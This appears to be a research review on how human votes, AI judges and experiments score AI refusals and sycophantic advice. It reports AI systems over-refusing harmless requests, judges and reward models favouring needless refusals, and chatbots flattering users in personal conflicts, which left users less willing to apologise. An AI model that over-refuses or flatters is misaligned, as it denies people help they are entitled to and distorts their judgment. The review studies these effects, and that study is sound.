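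Rude language in an AI answer is easy to judge alone, like the torn cover, but an invented statute is harder to judge that way, like the number of entries. An annotator who reads only the landlord's letter may not question the statute, but could become suspicious after seeing another letter that describes the law differently. Comparing answers side by side should therefore lead annotators to give more weight to hidden faults and less to obvious ones such as tone. It could also help them notice over-refusal, since a refusal to write the lawful notice looks safe by itself but unnecessary next to a harmless notice the landlord could send.

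| Finding | Prediction for AI answers | Evidence on AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reversals | People choose the cautious answer but put a higher price on the bold one | No published test seems to exist |
| Prominence effect | Overall choices favour the safer answer more than people's stated trade-offs do | No published test seems to exist |
| Joint and separate evaluation | Hidden faults count for more when answers appear side by side | A partial test, which didn't look at hidden faults |

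Bansal and colleagues partly tested this. They had people rate answers separately and also side by side, and the two sets of ratings implied different winners in 58 percent of 500 pairs. Hsee's work predicts such differences, but random disagreement between annotators could explain much of the result. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities in the two settings, but they did not test whether hard-to-judge qualities gained weight when the answers were seen together.

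Users normally see one answer at a time, so separate ratings are closer to how they experience an assistant. Separate ratings therefore better predict whether users will notice a fault, but they are not better at showing whether the fault exists. If raters notice the invented statute only when they see a correct letter beside it, the landlord will probably miss it too, and the tenant will still receive the threat.

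## Blind votes on public leaderboards, and AI judges on the same answers

On Arena, a public website, people compare AI answers to their own requests. Unlike the annotators developers hire, they get no pay or instructions. Their votes give researchers a large public record of how people react when an assistant refuses their requests. Researchers have also had AI judges compare some of the same answers.

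### How Arena collects votes

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where visitors see two unnamed models' answers to their request. They can vote for either one, declare a tie or say that both are bad, and they can continue the conversation with both models before deciding. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* adds that votes cast once the names are shown don't count towards the rankings, which makes it hard for a model to win votes on its company's reputation.

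The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later changed its name to LMArena and then Arena. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. LMArena (2025) reported a total of more than 3 million votes on over 400 models by May 2025. The site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula.

Arena votes are closer to revealed preferences than annotators' choices. Voters write the requests themselves and may need the answers. They don't have guidelines to follow or an employer to please, so a voter who likes the landlord's threatening letter has little reason to hide that preference.

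But a vote has almost no consequences for the voter. When the landlord votes, the letter and the refusal are both on the screen, and the landlord can copy the letter whichever answer they vote for. Copying it would reveal a preference in Samuelson's sense, but Arena records only the vote. A vote is an opinion, though the voter may have a personal interest in the request.

Voting is also voluntary, so the data reflect people's decisions both to use Arena and to vote, as Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) point out in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. Someone who reads a good answer and leaves has no effect on the ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard whose users are occasionally interrupted during ordinary chats to compare their current model's answer with another model's. This should reach more people who came for help.

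A single ranking doesn't show how much voters differ. Fradkin and colleagues used 128,317 votes from 2024 and 2025 to predict which of ten models' answers a person would prefer. In their simulations, an answer picked to suit the request beat the best single model's answer 54 percent of the time, and one picked to suit the person's tastes as well beat it 65 percent of the time. They didn't measure refusals, so their results don't show whether voters differ as much about those.

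### The refusal penalty

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how refusals fare in these votes. Pasch started with 57,477 Arena comparisons and kept the 49,938 in which the user made a single request. To find the refusals among the nearly 100,000 answers, Pasch labelled 3,500 by hand and trained a small language model to reproduce the labels. The model chose the right category out of five 88 percent of the time. Two of the categories are for disclaimers, which raise an ethical or technical concern but still attempt the task.

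| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

These figures include comparisons in which both models refused, which probably produced many of the ties. Ethical refusals won only 4 percent of comparisons with normal answers, while technical refusals won 13 percent. Ethical disclaimers, in which the model voiced a concern and then helped, won 27 percent.

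Voters also tend to favor long, heavily formatted answers, so LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, introduced rankings that adjust for style. Refusals are usually short, which could explain part of why they lose votes. Even after Pasch adjusted for length, the models that gave the two answers, the category of the other answer and how closely each answer matched the request, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21.

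Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because they seem judgmental to the user, while a technical refusal only states a limitation. The votes can't confirm this because voters don't give reasons. The two kinds of refusal also follow different requests. A voter who asks for today's gold price may distrust a rival model that invents one, which would help the technical refusal. Among ethical refusals, longer ones won more often, though experiments that vary only the wording can test this better.

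Voters most disliked refusals made on ethical grounds, and newer models still give them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 answers and found that most of the models in its sample justified their refusals this way, shifting the blame onto the user.

### Whether voters reject safety

Most of the refused requests in Pasch's data were apparently harmless, so the data support a narrower claim than "users reject safety." Pasch ran every request that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. About 70 percent of the refusals were to requests that the tool did not flag, including lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

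| Request | Ethical refusals | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as sensitive | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |

Refusals of unflagged requests account for about three-quarters of all losses. If the tool was right not to flag them, much of the refusal penalty is deserved, because the models were over-refusing.

The flags are a rough guide, though. The tool might miss a landlord's request for a "firm letter" that is meant to include false threats, and might flag a request for a violent scene in a novel.

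Even when the tool flagged the request, refusals won only about one comparison in five, leaving ties aside. Refusals of unflagged requests won about one in nine. Pasch also splits the flagged requests by topic, but reports identical results for sexual and violent requests, even though one group has 42 refusals and the other 234. That looks like a copying error, so the breakdown by topic may be unreliable.

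When a refusal loses on a flagged request, that doesn't prove voters wanted a harmful answer. The winning answer may have been a careful partial one, and Pasch doesn't report what the rival answers contained. Ties are also hard to interpret, because Arena has separate buttons for a tie and for two bad answers, but Pasch reports a single category. A voter who saw two refusals might have called it a tie because both were right or because both were useless.

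The people who vote on answers to harmful requests are the same people who made the requests. Someone who thinks an assistant should refuse to write threatening letters will rarely ask for one, so the data rarely include that person's view. Chiang and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 3 percent of Arena's requests. Votes on those requests reflect the preferences of people who ask for such things or are testing whether a model will comply, so they can't show what most users think an assistant should do.

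### Which features voters reward

People cast the votes in Pasch's data before 2025, on models that companies have since replaced. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven collections of human comparisons, including Arena votes on models as recent as Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. They didn't decide in advance to study refusals but used a method that searches for any difference between two answers that predicts people's choices:

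1. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one list from the other and train a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the difference using a few of 32 possible features. A typical pair has about four.
2. Another language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes it in words, such as "refuses user's request". A further model tries to recognize the feature in 300 other pairs from the description alone, and the researchers discard descriptions that fail this test.
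3. A regression estimates how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, adjusting for length.

On average, predictions from these features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as those from a full reward model. The features therefore explain much, but not all, of what voters prefer.

In the Arena votes, refusing the request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues also read examples, which helps settle a question that Pasch's data left open. In the examples where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request, the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

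Avoiding sexual descriptions or roleplay lowered the win rate by 14 points. This effect didn't change when the researchers removed every pair in which either model explicitly refused, so annoyance at refusals can't fully explain why voters favoured that content.

Anthropic's crowdworkers had the opposite preference. Answers that went along with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower than refusals. The crowdworkers saw different requests and models than Arena's voters did, but they were also told to judge harm, while Arena's voters could pick whichever answer they liked. Training one reward model on both datasets gives it contradictory signals about refusals.

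However, both annotators and voters seem to dislike evasion when the question is legitimate. In PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot conversations, answers that wouldn't express an opinion on a controversial topic did 14 points worse, and answers that gave substantive information about abortion did 11 points better.

Movva and colleagues then tested a reward model trained on the Arena votes on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a public test of whether reward models prefer the right answer. The model scored 8.9 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. It had learned from the votes to prefer unsafe answers.

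The researchers swapped the winner and the loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data got 46.2 percent of the safety questions right, a gain of 37 percentage points, with no significant loss on other skills such as mathematics and following instructions. But the swap replaced the voters' judgment with the researchers' own. If some of the 1,000 refusals were needless, the reward model would have learned to favour those as well.

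Swapping labels also moved 16 of the 30 models on the leaderboard by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to raise its chance of beating a previously equal opponent from 50 to about 66 percent. These shifts exaggerate how much refusing lowers a model's score, because the swap turns a refusal's loss into a win instead of leaving the vote out.

Companies have a strong incentive to win these votes. LMArena tells visitors that their preferences have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, and Arena shares conversation data with them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that this access may help developers select versions that do well on Arena and adapt to the requests made there. According to the programmer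 Simon Willison, the version of Llama 4 that topped the leaderboard in 2025 wasn't the one Meta released publicly. A developer who chooses between versions by votes alone will tend to favour the one that refuses less.

### Refusals and market shares

Refusals can also affect which language model people use and what they ask it. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this by fitting a discrete choice model to Arena data, which, like the Bradley–Terry formula, estimates the value of each option from people's choices. In their model, users decide whether to make a safe or a risky request and which language model will serve them best, given that it might refuse.

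Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares than open-source models, but refused more often. These refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests, which makes the market less concentrated. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary models could gain a larger share.

An invented example shows why. Suppose users value an answer from a strict model at 2, an answer from a permissive model at 1, and a refusal at 0. Neither model refuses safe requests, but the strict model refuses 60 percent of risky ones and the permissive model refuses 10 percent. The average value of a response to a risky request is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the strict model and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the permissive one. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these values into vote shares.

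| Requests | Value of strict model | Value of permissive model | Strict model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Risky, with different policies | 0.8 | 0.9 | 48% |
| Risky, if both models refuse 60% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |

The study's market shares are predictions about behaviour that Arena doesn't record, because Arena picks the two models and its voters never choose a supplier. The predictions are still useful for thinking about harm. If the landlord takes a refused request to a permissive model, the tenant still gets the threatening letter. The strict model is harmless in the sense that it didn't help, but its refusal didn't protect the tenant. If the permissive model gains users this way, its growing popularity partly reflects the harm it assists.

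### AI judges on the same answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish the use of AI judges in place of human voters. It found that strong models agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

An AI judge can agree with users on most comparisons and still largely disagree with them about refusals, because refusals are uncommon. Ethical refusals appeared in at most about 5 percent of Pasch's comparisons, so a judge could contradict the users on all of them and lose only about 5 points of overall agreement.

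In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) looked at these cases separately. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judged the same 49,938 pairs of answers that users had voted on. Like the users, they could pick either answer or declare a tie.

| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals: share won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals: share won, leaving out ties | 14% | 38% | 32% |
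| Technical refusals: share won | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical refusals: share won, leaving out ties | 26% | 31% | 27% |

Ethical refusals won three to four times as often with the AI judges as with users. This is partly because the AI judges declared far fewer ties, so normal answers won more often too. With ties left out, the gap is smaller but still large. Technical refusals, also with ties left out, did only slightly better with the AI judges than with users, so the judges weren't lenient towards refusals in general.

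Pasch calls the difference a "moderation bias". Both AI judges still picked the other answer more often than the ethical refusal, but they penalized ethical refusals less than users did. When Pasch adjusted for length and for what the other answer did, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

Pasch suspects that safety training causes the difference. A model trained to decline harmful requests may also favour other models' refusals. The study doesn't test this explanation. A simpler one is that the users wanted an answer and the AI judges didn't need one. Human annotators don't need one either, and Anthropic's crowdworkers also favoured refusals of violent or illegal requests.

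A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving human annotators the same pairs and instructions as the AI judges. If the annotators agreed with the judges, the users' stake in the answer would explain the gap. If they agreed with the users, safety training would be the more likely cause.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) studied the newer judges GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It applied the method of Movva and colleagues to 27,734 pairs of answers from Arena and from two datasets in which recruited participants made the choices. One feature was whether an answer fulfilled a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing it. The effect of doing so on the answer's win rate was about 4 percentage points lower when Claude judged than when people did, while the other two judges were closer to people.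 For inappropriate or harmful requests, the effect was about 6 points lower with both Claude and GPT-5.1 than with people.

These gaps point in the same direction as Pasch's but are much smaller. The smaller gaps don't establish that newer judges agree better with users, because some of the human choices came from recruited participants, who had less at stake than people seeking answers for themselves. Wedgwood and colleagues also estimated each feature's effect while holding the others constant, so their figures aren't comparable with Pasch's win rates.

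The same study found that GPT-5.1 favored cautious legal advice more than Reddit's users did. Reddit answers that kept to facts and formal procedures, instead of suggesting steps such as surveillance or lawsuits, gained about 16 points more with GPT-5.1 than with Reddit's users. Such caution can do harm, because a tenant who has received the landlord's letter may need to hear that a lawsuit is possible.

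### Whether AI judges reproduce stated norms

AI judges might favor ethical refusals because they have learned what people say an assistant should do. If so, they would share some of surveys' faults, including social desirability bias.

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for this bias in three small open models that labelled Twitter posts. Two of the tasks were to identify offensive language and hate speech. Kotte compared the models' labels with the dataset's and counted two kinds of error.

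| Task | Model | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Zephyr missed nearly three-quarters of the offensive posts, while Mistral and Qwen labelled more than half of the harmless posts as hate speech. On another task, 67.5 percent of the posts opposed abortion, but the models' estimates ranged from 28 to 44 percent because they labelled too many posts as neutral. Adding instructions about safety and fairness did not reliably fix these errors, and it lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9 to 37.1 percent.

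Kotte attributes both kinds of error on harmful posts to social desirability, since a model may avoid an unpleasant label or apply it too readily to avoid seeming permissive. This explanation is hard to test because it accounts for opposite errors. The models may instead be poor at the task, or they may apply a different definition of hate speech from the people who labelled the dataset. They are also much weaker than the judges in the other studies, and they labelled tweets instead of AI answers.

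A developer can't assume that all AI annotators lean the same way. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that the choice of system determined what counted as hate speech.

Checking only the totals won't reveal these problems. Zephyr labelled 43 percent of the posts as hate speech, exactly the right share. It had correctly identified 68.4 percent of the hateful posts and wrongly labelled 23.9 percent of the others, and the two errors happened to cancel out:

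0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 ≈ 0.43

A developer could make the same mistake with an AI judge that picked refusals as often as human annotators did but picked the wrong ones.

The evidence suggests that some AI judges partly reproduce a stated norm, to varying degrees. That norm may also be cruder than what people would say if asked. Someone who wants assistants to be safe may still want as much help as they can safely give, but *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that six reward models undervalued answers that partly comply.

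The most useful test would be to check which refusals the AI judges favour, because Pasch's comparison of users with AI judges doesn't separate flagged requests from unflagged ones. The judges may have given their extra wins to refusals to write the landlord's threatening letter, which most people would approve of, or to refusals to write the lawful notice, which users would be right to vote down.

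## Controlled experiments on refusals and flattery

Refusals lose in leaderboard votes, but it is hard to tell why from the votes. A model that refuses a request may also write worse answers, and the requests that models refuse differ from those they answer. Statistical adjustments like Pasch's account only for measured differences.

A researcher can avoid these problems by randomly choosing which answer each person sees. Suppose the researcher gives the landlord's request to 200 people and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether they see a letter or a refusal. The two groups should be alike on average, so a large gap between their ratings must come from the answers. The researcher can also vary the reason for the request, telling some people that the landlord wants to give lawful notice and others that the aim is to frighten the tenant. This separates a general dislike of refusals from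 a dislike of wrong ones.

### Five answers to the same request

*Let Them Down Easy!* describes an experiment in which 480 paid participants in the United States each judged eight answers, or 3,840 in total. The requests sounded innocent, such as how to light a fire without matches. The researchers supplied the motive by asking each participant to imagine either preparing for a camping trip or planning to burn the evidence of a crime.

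GPT-4o had written five answers to every request in advance:

- **Full compliance** answers the question completely.
- **Partial compliance** sounds cooperative but stays general, and doesn't mention that it leaves anything out.
- **Redirection** declines and offers related information instead.
- **Explained refusal** declines and gives a reason.
- **Direct refusal** declines without a reason.

Each participant received full answers to four requests and one of each of the other four strategies. In one group, the requests with harmless motives got full answers and those with harmful motives got the other strategies. The second group had the reverse. Participants rated each answer on several seven-point scales. The table gives the average difference in ratings between each strategy and full compliance.

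| Answer | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

Participants disliked every alternative to a full answer, but each of these penalties was less than half as large for partial compliance as for a direct refusal. Everyone judged answers to the same small set of requests, so a weak model or an unusual request can't explain the gap. The refusal penalty in public votes therefore seems to reflect a real dislike of refusals.

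The researchers recommend partial compliance as a way to keep users safe without annoying them, but their transparency ratings are a reason for caution. Participants rated answers that left information out without saying so as about as transparent as refusals that included a reason, probably because they didn't notice that anything was missing. A camper who gets a vague answer about lighting fires may go on believing that the assistant has nothing better to offer, when a refusal would have let them know to look elsewhere. The experiment didn't test partial answers in which the assistant admits that it is leaving something out.

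Models rarely comply in part. The nine models the researchers tested used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found it in only 4 percent of newer models' responses to harmful requests, compared with 17 percent for full compliance. That study counted an answer as partial if it gave a recognizable piece of what the user wanted, so a vague answer might not have qualified.

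### What the ethical rating measures

Participants also rated how appropriate each answer was "from an ethical standpoint". The response strategy accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in these ratings (eta squared = 0.219) and the motive for almost none (eta squared = 0.0004), even though one would expect helping a camper to be judged very differently from helping an arsonist.

The second figure makes people look more indifferent to motives than they were. It measures whether a harmful motive raised or lowered ratings across all the answers together. But a harmful motive should make a full answer less appropriate and a refusal more appropriate, and those two effects cancel out. The paper's regression coefficients imply roughly these averages for each combination, on the scale from 1 to 7:

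| Answer | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Participants rated a direct refusal as more appropriate, by about one point, when the person asking meant harm. The researchers conclude that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones, but by the same arithmetic, people with harmful motives were more satisfied with a direct refusal (about 2.4, compared with 1.7 for those with harmless motives).

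Participants rated a full answer to someone with a harmful motive as more ethical than any refusal. One explanation is that annoyance at refusals lowered their ethical ratings. A direct refusal and an explained refusal both withhold the information, so they should prevent the same amount of harm, yet participants rated the direct one as clearly less ethical. If ethical ratings partly reflect how pleasant an answer was to receive, developers can't use them as an independent check on satisfaction.

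There are two other explanations, though. The researchers told participants to consider how well the answer balanced helpfulness against potential harm, so a low rating for an unhelpful answer partly followed from the instructions. They had also screened every answer to make sure it contained nothing harmful. One participant had to imagine writing a speech against vaccines and asked how vaccines work. An accurate explanation would hardly help with that speech, and it seems reasonable to call it ethical. The experiment can't show how people would rate an answer that did real damage, such as the landlord's letter.

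The participants were also role-playing. Someone imagining being a criminal may rate the answers as that criminal would, and the researchers couldn't check who did so. Nobody needed the information or suffered from its misuse. These ratings are therefore stated preferences about an imagined situation, even though they look like user feedback.

At the end, participants said which of four kinds of request chatbots should refuse: those that invite offensive language, dangerous or sensitive content, violations of privacy, or false information. A researcher could compare these rules with each person's own ratings. For example, someone might say chatbots should refuse requests that violate privacy, but give a low rating to a refusal when the imagined motive was identity theft. The researcher could count these mismatches and test whether people were more forgiving of refusals that followed their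 own rules.

The paper gives only the overall share of participants who chose each category, so it doesn't show whether individuals broke their own rules. Even individual data would need careful interpretation, because the final question described blatant requests, such as asking for somebody's address, while the actual request was about which documents people need to prove their identity. A participant could consistently want a chatbot to refuse the first and answer the second. Participants also gave their rules after eight rounds of answers and refusals, which may have influenced them.

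### How reward models scored the same answers

The researchers gave the same five kinds of answer to five reward models and to GPT-4o acting as an AI judge. Each model scored the answers when the request came with no motive, with a harmless motive and with a harmful motive. For the innocent-sounding requests, most of the reward models changed their rankings sharply when the motive was harmful, moving direct refusals and refusals with an explanation to the top. Participants had ranked full compliance first whatever the motive.

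Reward models often ranked partial compliance last among the four alternatives, although it was participants' second favorite response after a full answer. A language model trained on those scores would learn to refuse openly instead. The scores were less consistent on a second set of 440 requests that sounded harmful but could be innocent in context. Two reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of the motive, while others ranked it lower. Developers who train the same language model on different reward models could therefore get assistants that refuse in different situations.

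It isn't clear that the reward models were wrong. They might have given partial compliance low scores because they were biased towards refusing, or because a deliberately vague answer is a poor one. Participants' preferences don't show which explanation is right, because participants may not have realized that the vagueness was deliberate.

### How often an assistant refuses

People usually see refusals among many other answers, so the frequency of refusals may matter too. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants a mix of correct and deliberately false answers to 18 general-knowledge questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. Depending on their group, participants also saw zero, two or four refusals. These were technical refusals, and in some groups the system explained that it had found too little or conflicting information.

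Participants rated their satisfaction with every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows their average satisfaction with the refusals.

| Refusals | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 answers | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 18 answers | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explanations clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when refusals were frequent, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues suggest that explanations can't make up for refusing too often. Participants may instead have tired of the wording, because there were only two explanations and those who saw four refusals read each one twice.

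Across all 18 answers, people who saw two explained refusals had an average satisfaction of 3.21, compared with 3.38 for those who saw none. The refusals themselves account for this difference. If 16 answers score 3.38 and two score 1.91, the average is

(16 × 3.38 + 2 × 1.91) / 18 ≈ 3.22

The researchers tested whether the refusals lowered people's opinion of the other answers and found no noticeable effect. The groups also gave the system as a whole similar ratings for qualities such as competence and trustworthiness. Low ratings for refusals therefore don't necessarily mean that users reject the product. However, people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the system that never refused.

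Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. This is a problem for health questions, because someone could act on a false answer. Training a system on these satisfaction scores would have rewarded it for guessing.

The experiment probably understates how much people care about false answers in real life, because the participants hadn't chosen the questions and weren't going to rely on the answers. A patient checking a dose might well prefer a refusal to a guess, but only if they suspected the answer was a guess.

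### Advice that takes the user's side

Refusals annoy people but may protect someone, while flattery can please people and still do harm. Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how sycophantic advice affects people in a personal conflict.

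In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had described a conflict on the website Reddit and that other users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how flattering advice changed their average ratings compared with critical advice.

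| | First imagined conflict | Second imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Willingness to repair meant that participants agreed they should apologize, do something to improve matters or change their own behaviour. They also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50 percent apologized or admitted fault after flattering advice, compared with 75 percent after critical advice.

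Yet they rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They trusted the flattering system more, and in the real conflicts they were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair".

Ratings given in the moment can't measure this harm because the advice changes the judgment people use to rate it. Suppose a landlord who has shouted at a tenant asks an assistant whether that was wrong, and the assistant replies that anyone would have lost patience. If the landlord believes this, the reply will seem accurate as well as kind, and the landlord will rate it highly.

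Asking people again later may not help either, because someone who never apologizes doesn't find out how the other person would have responded. The shoppers who received bad advice in Liang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, learned it was bad when their purchases arrived.

The size of the harm is less certain because the study compared an approving chatbot with a critical one. In a preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "morally unacceptable". Some of the gap could come from criticism making people more apologetic. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of those apologies may have been unnecessary. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies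 as approval. They also measured people's intentions after one paid session of about 20 minutes, not whether anyone later made peace.

### Longer use and neutral comparisons

Later experiments fill some of these gaps. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

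Participants found the flattering chatbot more helpful and understanding than the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions over the same period, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The difference is small, the measure was exploratory, and they spent no less time with other people. If the effect is real, ratings of the chatbot wouldn't capture it, because they don't measure how people feel about their friends.

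The researchers also had 500 other people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels. The flattering one was the chatbot that 54.6 percent of the participants most wanted to continue with, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Another experiment, with 1,099 people, weakens the case that flattery itself damages judgment in conflicts. After one conversation, people who used the flattering chatbot were no more inclined to blame the other person than those who used the neutral one, and no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blame and perspective-taking are different measures from willingness to apologize, but the results fit the suspicion that the critical chatbot produced part of the earlier gap.

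People don't always approve of more flattery, either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make choices such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger. Each participant first said which way they leaned, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. An ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the participant's side than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected the chatbot to push them apart.

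The researchers also tested a chatbot instructed to flatter more. It did less than the ordinary chatbot to bring people closer together, but it did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot did. Participants rated it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also less willing to use it again, though that result was only marginally significant. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that ordinary chatbots may already flatter people about as much as they like. People may also welcome flattery more when they want to hear that they behaved well than when they have money to invest.

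These results don't show whether approval ratings would fall as the harm became obvious. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people who talked to a flattering chatbot about real conflicts. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and their interest in using it again, but made no clear difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A developer who tracked only the ratings could wrongly conclude from the drop that the warning had protected users.

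## What users reject in live products

Users of a live product have more at stake than participants in an experiment, but most don't react to an answer, and those who do rarely give a reason.

### Ways to turn an answer down

| Signal | What the user does | What it may mean besides harm |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Presses a button below the answer | The answer was wrong, dull or a refusal |
| Regenerating | Asks for another version | The user wants several drafts to choose from |
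| Rephrasing | Sends the request again in other words | The original request was unclear |
| Complaint in the conversation | Writes that something is wrong or missing | The user has a particular taste or has changed their mind |
| Formal report | Writes to the company or flags the answer | The user objects to a rule, a bill or a technical fault |
| Cancelling | Stops paying or deletes the app | The price rose, a rival improved or the need went away |

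The landlord who wants a threatening letter could send all of these signals without objecting to the false threats. They might regenerate the letter because it wasn't frightening enough, report a refusal as a fault, and cancel when the next version also refused.

Users also complain publicly in app-store reviews, and many of the angriest reviews are not about the answers. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) analyzed such reviews and found that 37.9 percent were negative overall, compared with 89 percent of those about signing up, such as having to verify a phone number, and 73 percent of those about prices and the limits on free use. Users of Microsoft Copilot objected to advertisements.

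Sentiment can also fall after a model's release for reasons unrelated to the model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, links a fall in sentiment after the release of Claude 4.1 partly to a weekly usage limit that Anthropic had announced about two weeks earlier. A developer who blamed only the new model's answers would have tried to fix those and left the limit unaddressed.

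### Complaints in chat logs

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to rate about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. The researchers then had a language model look for praise or frustration in the developers' next messages. It found one or the other in about 8 percent of turns, and frustration was about seven times as common as praise. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of messages themselves, the model's labels matched theirs 75 percent of the time.

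Frustration only weakly predicted who would stop using the assistant. The correlation between a developer's average sentiment over four weeks and whether they came back in the next four was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2 percent of the variation. Nam and colleagues also warn that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that contains a subtle mistake.

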